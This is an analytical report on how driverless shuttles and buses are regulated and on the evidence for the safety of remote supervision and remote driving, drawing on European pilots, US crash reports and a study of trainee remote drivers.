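The UN also writes technical regulations for vehicles, but so far they are of little use for driverless shuttles. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while a driver sits ready to take over, so it does not suit a vehicle with no driver on a city street. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a much broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. Even if adopted on schedule, it would normally take effect the following January, too late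 for the shuttles that lost their on-board operators in 2026. Such regulations deal mainly with the vehicle and its maker's evidence of safety. A national or local authority still decides where the vehicle may carry passengers and who must supervise it.

**Germany.** The Road Traffic Act gives the technical supervisor four main duties:

- assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and release it if appropriate
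- switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- evaluate the vehicle's messages about its own condition and act on them
- contact the passengers without delay when the vehicle has put itself into the minimal risk condition

All of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so the supervisor need not watch continuously. The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but contacting passengers takes time, and the supervisor must do it while also trying to get the shuttle moving. A 2022 ordinance assigns other parts of the on-board operator's job to the vehicle's keeper, including a check before the day's service. The authorities must also approve the operating area.

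A separate ordinance of December 2025 governs remote driving and treats the person steering remotely as the driver. A German service that wanted its technical supervisor to steer a stuck shuttle past a van would therefore have to comply with both sets of rules.

Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving, in force since 1 March 2025, allows vehicles with nobody on board on approved routes. According to Sauvain, an operator must monitor the vehicle in real time from within Switzerland, which would rule out a control centre abroad like Navya's in Lyon. The operator counts as the vehicle's driver while driving it remotely. The law prescribes no standard training for the job, and the study's leaders recommend a national certificate with practical exercises.

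How many people a service employs could depend on whether it operates under German or Swiss law. With ten shuttles that each need help every two hours, a German supervisor could in principle do other work for 45 minutes of every hour. A Swiss operator has to monitor the whole time, so would probably need a colleague to watch the other nine shuttles while helping one.

The United Kingdom has for years allowed trials without special permission, provided that a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, is ready and able to take control. Companies that want to carry passengers with no driver need permission. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a full licensing system for them, which the government plans to bring into force in 2027. Until then, they can apply for a permit for an "automated passenger service".

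The central government grants this permit, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. By October 2026, Transport for London had not published its guidance on when it would consent, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee. The committee wants Transport for London to demand clear plans for accessibility, passenger safety, data sharing and contact with the emergency services, and wants the government to hand over the licensing power altogether. Under the Act, the authority granting a permit has to consider whether the service will improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need. A service can thus get a permit before it has solved the wheelchair problem, but the permit holder must publish reports on how it meets these passengers' needs and protects all its passengers.

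### Services with and without an on-board operator

| Service | Where it runs | Who is on board | Without a safety driver since |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParkShuttle, Rotterdam | 1.8 km, mostly its own track | Passengers only | 1999 |
| Resorts World Sentosa, Singapore | A resort | Passengers only | July 2025 |
| Line 301, Tampere | City streets | Passengers only | 24 June 2026 |
| Stavanger | City streets and a tunnel | Passengers and a host | Approved in April 2026, start planned for late July |
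| Zurich Airport | Airport grounds | Nobody at first, then employees | September 2026 |
| ATL Spoke, Atlanta | City streets, about a mile | Passengers and an attendant who can drive | Still has one |

**Stavanger** has the most demanding route. According to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*, the bus can carry up to 52 people, several times as many as a typical shuttle. It usually drives at 40 km/h on a 2.6-kilometre route that includes a tunnel of about 800 metres.

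Anyone who wants to test a self-driving vehicle in Norway must apply to the road authority, Statens vegvesen, even for a closed or private site, according to its guidance for applicants, *Veiledning til søker*. The company must submit a risk assessment, operating procedures and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the service is safe enough. These documents apply to one vehicle on one route, so approval in Stavanger doesn't carry over to another city.

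The decision rested mainly on experience. The bus had been carrying passengers with a safety driver since 2022, first on simple streets and then, from 2023, through the tunnel and junctions with traffic lights. Staunstrup (2026) reports in *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss* that, after Sweden withdrew the Gothenburg permit, the Norwegian authority held that the accident had not changed the risks in Stavanger. That conclusion is defensible if the authority was judging the route, since few other streets have trams following so closely. It is less reassuring about the software, which also brakes for oncoming vehicles in Stavanger.

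Accounts of the permission differ in detail. Urban Transport Magazine writes that it covers selected sections of the line, while Tu.no describes a much longer route than before. Both could be true if the bus runs without a safety driver on only part of the new route.

Removing the driver has hardly reduced staffing, because the bus still needs control-centre operators and a host who helps passengers and deals with unexpected problems. One job has become two, at least until one control-centre operator looks after several buses. According to Urban Transport Magazine, the key question is whether the system can grow beyond a single vehicle. But keeping the host solves most of the problems in this section's first table, including wheelchairs, disputes and evacuation, and lets the company learn how often passengers need a person before it removes the host.

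**Tampere** went further with a simpler vehicle. Its buses travel at up to 25 km/h, and compulsory seat belts reduce the risk from hard braking. The line had run with a safety driver since November 2025. The city bases its decision on seven months of experience and on test results, but its announcement gives no figures for either, such as how often the safety driver had to step in.

Zurich Airport removed the safety driver from its two shuttles before letting passengers in. The shuttles, developed with the Chinese company WeRide, had been in testing since March 2025, and staff now monitor them from a remote cockpit. The airport expected to admit its own employees after about four weeks of empty trips, according to Borrás. This order is cautious because any fault that only the safety driver had been correcting would show up while the vehicle is empty.

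In Singapore, WeRide has run a small driverless bus at Resorts World Sentosa, a holiday resort, since June 2024, and took the staff off it in July 2025 after a year of supervised service. WeRide also supplies the vehicles for Grab's services in Punggol, which opened to the public in April 2026 on routes of 10 to 12 kilometres, but these still have safety operators. Since the developer is the same, the busier and longer public routes are the most likely reason for the difference, though the vehicles also differ, as most of those in Punggol are five-seaters.

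**Atlanta** still has an attendant on every shuttle, despite news reports of shuttles without drivers. The attendants stay in contact with a command centre run by Beep, according to WSB-TV, so the service has both on-board and remote staff. Each of the four vehicles carries up to 12 passengers and meets US accessibility rules, according to Atlanta Beltline, the organisation behind the pilot. A $1.75 million grant pays for the 12-month pilot, in which shuttles run every 12 to 15 minutes from noon to 10 p.m. The pilot will therefore produce evidence about passengers and how the software performs, but not about running without an attendant.

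### Was Stavanger the first in Europe?

The claim to be first varies by source. IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026) applies it to a scheduled bus with permission to operate without supervision on board. Tu.no makes a broader claim, calling this the first time any self-driving bus in Europe has driven on the roads without a safety driver.

Tampere's buses carried passengers without safety drivers before Stavanger's did, although Stavanger's approval came first, in April. The Tampere buses began running this way on 24 June 2026, as part of the city's regular public transport. A month later, Tu.no still described Stavanger's start as yet to come. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee wrote that fully autonomous passenger services had yet to launch in Europe. It overlooked Tampere, unless it meant only taxi-like services.

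A French service may have been earlier. In February 2025, WeRide (2025) prematurely announced the "first European fully driverless commercial deployment" of its small bus, between the high-speed railway station and a business park near Valence. The vehicles are six metres long, carry eight passengers and share open roads with other traffic. A month later, James (2025) reported in *France issues WeRide with Level 4 driverless permit* that the company had just received its permit for driverless testing and planned to remove the staff by July 2025, with one remote supervisor for several vehicles. If it kept to that plan, Valence was about a year ahead of both Tampere and Stavanger.

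Rotterdam's ParkShuttle, a quarter of a century older than any of them, has linked a metro station with a business park since 1999, with some interruptions. It carried about 1,200 passengers a day in 2018. Its six vehicles travel at up to 32 km/h and find their position from small magnets in the road surface. A steward rode on board during the early tests, but not in regular service. Most of the track is closed to other traffic, although cars, cyclists and pedestrians cross it at several places. The planned extension to the river would put the shuttles on a public road with other vehicles.

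Stavanger was probably the first European city with permission to run a full-size bus without a safety driver on a scheduled route in ordinary traffic. A broader claim to be first would be harder to support, since the ParkShuttle, a small shuttle, had long carried passengers without staff on board, on a track that keeps most other traffic away.

It also had an accident relevant to remote staffing. Soon after the second generation of vehicles entered service, the system lost communication during start-up. While restarting it, the supervisor mistakenly allowed two empty vehicles to enter a single-lane section from opposite ends. Each detected the other too late to avoid a collision. A driver in either vehicle would probably have seen the other coming and stopped earlier. The remedy on a single-lane track is a railway-style interlock, which keeps a second vehicle out until the first has left,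 whatever the supervisor commands.

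## What the evidence shows about the safety of remote operation

The ParkShuttle collision is a rare documented case of a remote supervisor's mistake causing two shuttles to crash. Most evidence on remote operation comes from cars, often with a safety driver on board. The evidence also varies in how directly it measures harm, and the table lists the most direct kind first.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Vehicles | Role of the remote person |
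|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rates | Crashes per kilometre over a long distance | Driverless taxis | Assistance |
| Crash reports and investigations | What happened in a particular case | Driverless taxis | Driving and assistance |
| Interventions in traffic | How often a safety driver has to correct a remote driver | Cars | Driving |
| Pilots | Whether a service can run, and what interrupts it | Shuttles | Mostly monitoring |
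| Simulator experiments | The effect of one factor, such as delay | Mostly cars | Both |
| Hazard analyses | What could go wrong | Shuttles and cars | Both |

Simulators let researchers change one thing at a time, as the Munich team did with delay and picture quality. But participants know nobody can get hurt, so the number of simulated crashes is a poor guide to the number on real streets.

### What Waymo's crash rate covers

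Waymo claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million miles (204 million km) of fully autonomous driving. Fortune (2026) reports the figure and also quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that we don't yet know whether a driverless taxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Both can be right, because Waymo's figure covers only serious-injury crashes and uses the average driver as its baseline, while Zipper is referring to all crashes on comparable trips.

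Waymo's remote staff advise the cars without driving them, so its crash rate is evidence about remote assistance, but it reflects the software and the staff together. The software drives and can reject advice, so the crash rate could stay low even if the staff gave a fair number of bad answers. The rate also does not apply to a shuttle with different software and sensors.

In at least one crash, a remote agent became involved only after the collision. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in Santa Monica braked for a student on foot but still hit the student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This help was useful, but it does not replace a person on board who might see the student first.

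### Crashes with a remote driver

Companies in the United States have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Tesla blacked out its descriptions of these crashes until May 2026. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reported that a remote operator had been driving in two of them, in which one car hit a fence and the other a construction barricade in Austin. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget.

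A third crash followed in Houston the same month. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes Tesla's description. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road, and while a remote operator was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph (3 km/h). Nobody was hurt. Tesla called the stump "hidden", so a driver in the car might have missed it too. Tesla wrote of a "remote assistance operator", but elsewhere the same filing lists that person as the driver. A search of such reports for "assistance" would therefore find a case of remote driving.

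*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, reports that the count had reached five by November. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote operator took over. The fifth report does not explain why the car needed a remote driver.

Companies file crash reports only after a collision, not when a remote operator gets the car out safely. This explains Electrek's observation that every remote intervention mentioned in a crash report ended in a collision. Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators step in, so nobody outside the company can calculate the operators' crash rate.

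Crash counts still allow a rough comparison of remote driving with the rest of the service. Motorhead counts 43 crashes of Tesla's driverless taxis since July 2025, with and without a safety monitor on board. Five of these, about 12%, involved a remote driver. The crash rates per kilometre would be equal only if remote operators drove about 12% of the total distance. That seems unlikely, because they mainly take over when a car is stuck and may drive only below 10 mph. If they drove 1% of the distance, their crash rate was about 13 times that of the rest of the service.

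This doesn't prove that remote drivers are worse than the software, because they take over in situations the software could not handle. Other road users also caused many of the remaining crashes. The three remote-driving crashes with detailed public descriptions were all minor collisions with fixed objects at 9 mph (14 km/h) or less. A mistake at those speeds usually damages a bumper, but it could seriously injure a pedestrian.

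Motorhead also looked at more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, have filed since 2021. None describes a remote operator driving at the time. For Waymo, this is probably because its staff don't drive remotely. Electrek quotes a February 2026 letter in which Waymo told a US senator that it "has not used remote driving". The one exception the letter mentions is that specially trained staff can move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but Waymo says they have done this only in training.

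### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistance avoids steering errors, but the assistant can still give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up pupils. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, which under Texas law means drivers must wait. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

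The software had responded correctly until a human overrode it with a wrong one-word answer. Network delay is the usual concern about remote operation, but a faster network would not have prevented this error.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong. Four other vehicles had driven past the bus before the agent replied, which may have made it look as if traffic did not have to stop. Those drivers could see the bus directly and still broke the same law, so the case does not show that remote assistants are less reliable than drivers on the road.

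The January incident was part of a wider problem. The Austin school district has counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the rules around school buses, according to School Bus Fleet, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, a month before the incident. It is unclear how many of the other cases involved a remote agent, or how many similar questions Waymo's agents have answered correctly.

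A shuttle that waits for permission at a crossing or junction depends on a human answer in the same way. One precaution would be to make the risky answer harder to give than the cautious one. The shuttle could accept "keep waiting" from one operator immediately, but require a second look before driving past anything its software had identified as a possible stop signal.

### Trainee remote drivers in Las Vegas

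The most detailed figures on remote driving in city traffic come from Vay, a Berlin company whose staff drive cars from a control centre. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) covers drives by 25 Vay trainees in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. The trainees, 21 men and four women aged 22 to 44, had held a driving licence for at least two years and completed Vay's standard training programme. They drove 14,292 km on public roads in about 650 hours.

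Each trainee sat at a station with three screens, a steering wheel with force feedback, pedals, and headphones that carried the traffic noise. The display showed the current delay and the car's expected path, with an extra metre of clearance marked on either side. A safety driver sat in the car. The trainee announced each intended manoeuvre, and the safety driver took over with the pedals or steering wheel if the trainee did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation.

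Hans and Adamy counted 183 interventions caused by trainees' mistakes, about one every 78 km or every three and a half hours. They later classified these interventions from video. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in their paper.

| Reason for the intervention | Number | Share | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely response to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 38% | 46 at junctions; 42 below 10 km/h |
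| Leaving the lane | 41 | 22% | 32 to the left; 18 below 10 km/h |
| Braking too late for a sign or signal | 35 | 19% | 27 by trainees with under 200 km of experience |
| Wrong or late response to a light turning red | 14 | 8% | 9 above 31 km/h |
| Other | 24 | 13% | – |

In 25 of the 27 late-braking cases among the least experienced trainees, the trainee had seen the sign or signal and called it out but did not brake hard enough or soon enough, so a sharper picture would not have helped much. Hans and Adamy suggest that trainees needed time to learn to judge their braking from a screen, without feeling the car slow down. They add that missing sensations, delay and distorted spatial perception may explain why trainees left the lane in turns. When a light changed to red, the trainee usually reacted but made the wrong choice, either trying to get across or braking too hard.

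Interventions fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km of remote driving and levelled off after about 400 to 500 km. In the three largest categories, trainees with less than 200 km of experience caused 110 interventions over 4,133 km, or one every 38 km. Those with 200 to 800 km caused 35 over 10,159 km, or one every 290 km. The more experienced group also drove faster, averaging about 23 km/h compared with 18 km/h, so the improvement did not come from driving more slowly.

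Hans and Adamy support this with chi-square tests, which check whether counts differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The reasons for interventions differed significantly between trainees with under 200 km of experience and those with 200 to 500 km (χ² = 21.70, p = 0.006) or 500 to 800 km (χ² = 19.61, p = 0.012). The two more experienced groups did not differ significantly from each other (χ² = 5.70, p = 0.681). Because the tests compare reasons, and the paper mentions no adjustment for distance, they are better evidence that the mix of mistakes changed than that the rate fell. The fall from one intervention every 38 km to one every 290 km is stronger evidence than the tests.

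Practice may not explain all of that fall. Only 18 of the 25 trainees contributed data for the range from 200 to 500 km, and 16 for 500 to 800 km. If the weaker ones left early, the average would have improved without anyone learning anything. Vay may also have improved its equipment during the 16 months, and safety drivers may have given experienced colleagues more time to correct themselves. Still, an almost eightfold difference is large, and a company planning remote driving would be wise to keep a safety driver on board for at least a new operator's first 400 km.

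The most relevant finding for shuttles is that 60 of the 110 interventions for leaving the lane or not responding to other road users and obstacles occurred below 10 km/h. Driving slowly reduces the harm a remote driver can do, but it doesn't prevent these mistakes. Low speed may not make them more likely either, because cars drive slowly mainly at junctions, where there is more to get wrong, and the paper does not give the distance driven at each speed.

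The conditions were also favourable. Trainees drove only in daylight and without rain, snow or ice, on streets with a speed limit of at most 35 mph (56 km/h) and a sufficient mobile connection. Hans and Adamy left out interventions caused by technical failures or by other road users' misbehaviour, so the true number was probably higher than 183. Excluding them makes sense in a study of training, but technical failures such as a lost connection are one of the main ways remote driving differs from ordinary driving. Hans works in Vay's operational safety department, so the company had an interest in the result and controlled the data.

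### Why an intervention is not a crash

A safety driver's job is to step in before anyone knows whether it is necessary. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the 183 mistakes would have ended in a crash and which in a late stop a metre past the line.

If one in ten interventions prevented a crash, the trainees would otherwise have crashed about 18 times, or once every 780 km. If one in a thousand did, they would have crashed about once every 78,000 km. The data are consistent with both rates, so the study can compare novices with experienced trainees but can't show whether either group could drive safely without someone in the car.

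A safety driver also changes how the remote driver behaves. Trainees who know that someone will brake for them may take a gap they would otherwise leave, or they may drive more carefully because a colleague is watching. Neither effect would appear in the count of interventions. If the safety driver fails to react, as happened when the remotely driven Loxo vehicle touched a parked vehicle in Bern, a serious mistake may cause a crash without being counted as an intervention.

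Interventions on a shuttle usually serve a different purpose from those in a remotely driven car. On-board operators in Hamburg stepped in far more often than Vay's safety drivers in Las Vegas, but mostly to help the software, whereas Vay's safety drivers were correcting a remote driver's bad driving. The lower figure from Las Vegas is therefore not evidence that a remote driver is safer than a shuttle's software.

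### Three shuttle pilots

Much of the evidence from shuttles comes from a European project that ran from October 2020 to March 2022. TalTech's *Sohjoa Last Mile* describes the project's aim as studying "true driverless driving". The partners ran three pilots in 2021, in Kongsberg (Norway), Gdansk (Poland) and Tallinn (Estonia), mostly away from ordinary traffic.

| | Kongsberg, final phase | Gdansk | Tallinn |
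|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Closed technology park | Cemetery | University campus |
| Distance | 358 km | 989 km | Not reported |
| Passengers | 112 | 2,017 | 539 |
| Remote person's role | Watching, stopping, confirming restarts | Watching and some driving, on 7 days | Watching, with a stop button |
| Nearest staff | Up to 5 minutes away on foot | On board | Normally within 50 metres |
| Interventions | 25 | 68 | One in a stretch of 58 days |

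**Kongsberg** came closest to running without staff. Sohjoa Last Mile's *The Kongsberg Pilot* (2022) describes how the company Applied Autonomy removed the operator in stages. An EasyMile shuttle first ran for at least 100 hours with an operator on board, then for 50 with a trainee supervisor also watching from a control centre. For another 50 hours, the supervisor was in charge while the operator rode out of uniform and behaved like a passenger. From 21 September to 4 November, the operator waited elsewhere in the park. The Norwegian road authority required the operator to be able to reach the shuttle within five minutes, because the shuttle could not get round obstacles by itself and might block the road.

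The route was flat and closed to the public, and the shuttle was limited to 11 km/h. The supervisor could see in front of, behind and inside the shuttle, talk to passengers and stop the vehicle, but could not drive it. If the supervisor could not confirm that it was safe to continue after an emergency stop, the field operator had to walk to the shuttle.

Sohjoa Last Mile reports that emergency stops and interventions both fell significantly during the pilot, but the shuttle also drove much less in the final phase. Per 100 km, interventions fell from 29 to 7, while emergency stops rose slightly, from 15 to 16. Better parking by the park's employees and small corrections to the shuttle's path explain part of the fall in interventions. Interventions probably also fell because the team put an operator back on board whenever a delivery vehicle was going to block the path for long.

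The team did the same when a camera failed, so some of the 358 km may have been driven with an operator on board. Sohjoa Last Mile does not give the distance driven without one. The pictures sometimes froze for reasons that nobody found, but the network was not the cause, since the map kept updating while a picture was frozen. The cameras also worked poorly in bright sunlight. The shuttle had a function for overtaking obstacles, but the team left it off because the supervisor could not see well enough to approve the manoeuvre.

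Sohjoa Last Mile's *Guidelines for organisational set up to launch fully autonomous mobility services* describes a plan for remote driving that failed in Gdansk, where an iseAuto shuttle ran on a 1.1-kilometre avenue through the city's largest cemetery. The contract required the provider to remove the on-board operator partway through. The provider refused because cars were driving too fast among the pedestrians and the mobile connection was unreliable.

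Remote operation needed an upload speed of about 10 megabits per second. When many people were visiting, the speed often dropped to 5 or 6, sometimes to 2, and sometimes the connection failed completely. None of the four Polish networks was good enough throughout, and a 200-metre stretch was always too weak. The pictures on the outer screens blurred, and at times the remote operator could not communicate with the shuttle. The team also tried operating it from Estonia but gave up because it became too slow.

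Remote operation took place on seven days, during which the shuttle covered 239 km. The published figures do not show how much of this distance a person drove remotely. The account is inconsistent about whether the vehicle operator was on board on those days, but a travel assistant always was. Most interventions had nothing to do with the technology. At least 29 were stops for funeral processions, and others were to let passengers off between stops. A remote operator would have had trouble handling the passengers' requests because the shuttle had no two-way intercom.

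The city also learned, only towards the end, that the iseAuto's safety sensors were off in manual mode. The driver was then the only protection against a collision, and relying on the driver alone is far more dangerous when they are watching a blurred screen remotely than when they are inside the shuttle.

**Tallinn** had the smoothest operation but the least remote control. *Tallinn Pilot Report 2021* (Läll, Kalda and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety person who stood outside the shuttle with a radio stop button. The shuttle stopped if it lost the radio signal. A second person watched its video and sensor data from an office and had a separate button. The team tested remote driving outside service hours without incident, but never used it during scheduled service.

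The safety person did many things that would have been harder for the person in the office. Some people tried to open the door of the moving shuttle from outside, and others stood in front of it to see whether it would stop. The safety person could usually deter them with a wave of the hand. Before crowded trips, the safety person went to the stop and asked passengers to sit down, because an emergency stop from as little as 7 km/h can throw a standing passenger to the floor.

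During the pilot, a lidar bracket also broke, several fuses blew and a door did not close fully. Läll and colleagues point out that a person on board may hear, smell or feel a part beginning to fail, whereas a remote operator receives only what the sensors transmit. They recommend sharing the safety person's work among several people to keep attention from drifting during long calm stretches, such as the 58 days with a single intervention.

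### How much a clean record proves

Even a pilot without a single crash proves little if it was short. Suppose that crashes happen at random at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then

P = e^(−λn)

If this probability is below 5%, a clean record would be so surprising that we can reject that rate. Setting P to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or roughly

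λ = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest crash rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with no crash in n kilometres. The next table shows what crash-free driving over various distances would establish.

| Distance without a crash | Highest rate still plausible | Equivalent to one crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 358 km (Kongsberg's final phase) | 8,400 per million km | 119 km |
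| 989 km (Gdansk) | 3,000 per million km | 330 km |
| 14,292 km (Vay's trainees) | 210 per million km | 4,800 km |
| 3 million km | 1 per million km | 1 million km |

Even if Vay's trainees had no crashes while a safety driver was there to help them, their record could not rule out a rate of one crash every 4,800 km. At that rate, a person who drove 15,000 km a year would have about three crashes a year, which nobody would accept.

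Showing that the crash rate is below one per million kilometres takes 3 million kilometres without a crash. The Gdansk shuttle covered 33 km on a normal day, so it would need about 250 years. A hundred such shuttles would need two and a half years. A single crash would raise the required distance to about 4.7 million km. Companies can pool data from many vehicles, but only if the routes, software, network and staff are similar enough. Driving in a closed park provides little evidence of safety at a city-centre junction.

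The safety of remote assistance is better measured per answer than per kilometre. If operators answer 300 questions without a mistake, the same rule shows only that they are wrong less than 1% of the time. At the 50 requests a day estimated earlier for ten shuttles, an error rate of 1% would mean a wrong answer every other day. To show that operators are wrong less than once in 10,000 answers, the same service would need 30,000 correct answers in a row, which would take 600 days. Most wrong answers would do no harm, but the school bus case shows why a company should record even the harmless ones.

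### Safety arguments when the mileage is short

A small shuttle service cannot wait until it has driven millions of kilometres, so authorities have to rely partly on a safety case, as Norway does. A safety case divides the claim that a service is safe into smaller claims that the company can test or inspect.

Safety assessments usually start with a hazard analysis, a systematic list of what could go wrong. Läll and colleagues divide the risks in Tallinn into those involving teleoperation, the safety person on site, passengers and other road users. Such a list doesn't give probabilities, but it can include dangers that probably wouldn't show up in a few hundred kilometres of driving. For example, Läll and colleagues warn that a shuttle that loses its connection could be more dangerous if it keeps repeating the last command than if it coasts.

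The company can then test that danger directly by cutting the connection. If the shuttle stops safely in all 3,000 tests under varied conditions, then by the rule of three, the safe stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the connection drops once every 100 km of remote driving, a failed stop should happen less than once every 100,000 km. Demonstrating this by ordinary driving would take 300,000 km, while 3,000 tests at two minutes each take 100 hours.

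This is a good argument, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, and it depends on its assumptions being true. Tests done only on dry asphalt are weak evidence of how a shuttle will behave on a wet slope. In Gdansk, the shuttle's sensors were off in manual mode, so an argument that assumed it would brake for pedestrians no matter who was driving would have been wrong. A safeguard can also fail when it is needed. Vy's risk assessment in Gothenburg relied on the safety driver to take control, and in Austin the person who was supposed to resolve the car's uncertainty about a school bus resolved it wrongly.

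Another weakness is that in Kongsberg, EasyMile let the operator leave the shuttle although the pilot had missed two of the limits set for that step. The limits included no interventions because of a risk, no unexplained emergency stops, and fewer than one emergency stop of any kind in ten hours. Sohjoa Last Mile reports that the pilot met all but two, with one unexplained stop and too many encounters with other vehicles. EasyMile accepted both, reasoning that the encounters annoyed passengers but were not dangerous in themselves.

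Yet the shuttle made 241 emergency stops over 1,628 km in the first three phases. At its average speed of 6.7 km/h, that is about one an hour, ten times the limit. EasyMile was willing to disregard stops caused by programming errors, which may explain the difference, but Sohjoa Last Mile does not show the calculation. Applied Autonomy later concluded that such strict requirements had perhaps been unnecessary, because some of them affected passengers' comfort more than their safety.

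That may be true, and a sudden stop at 11 km/h in a closed park is less dangerous than one in front of a tram. But the company that wanted to run the service and the manufacturer of the shuttle settled these questions between themselves after seeing the results. A safety argument is more convincing if an independent authority agrees to the limits beforehand and the company publishes every result, including stops that it considers harmless. The argument must also remain open to revision after the on-board operator leaves, because the first months without one will provide evidence that no supervised trial could.
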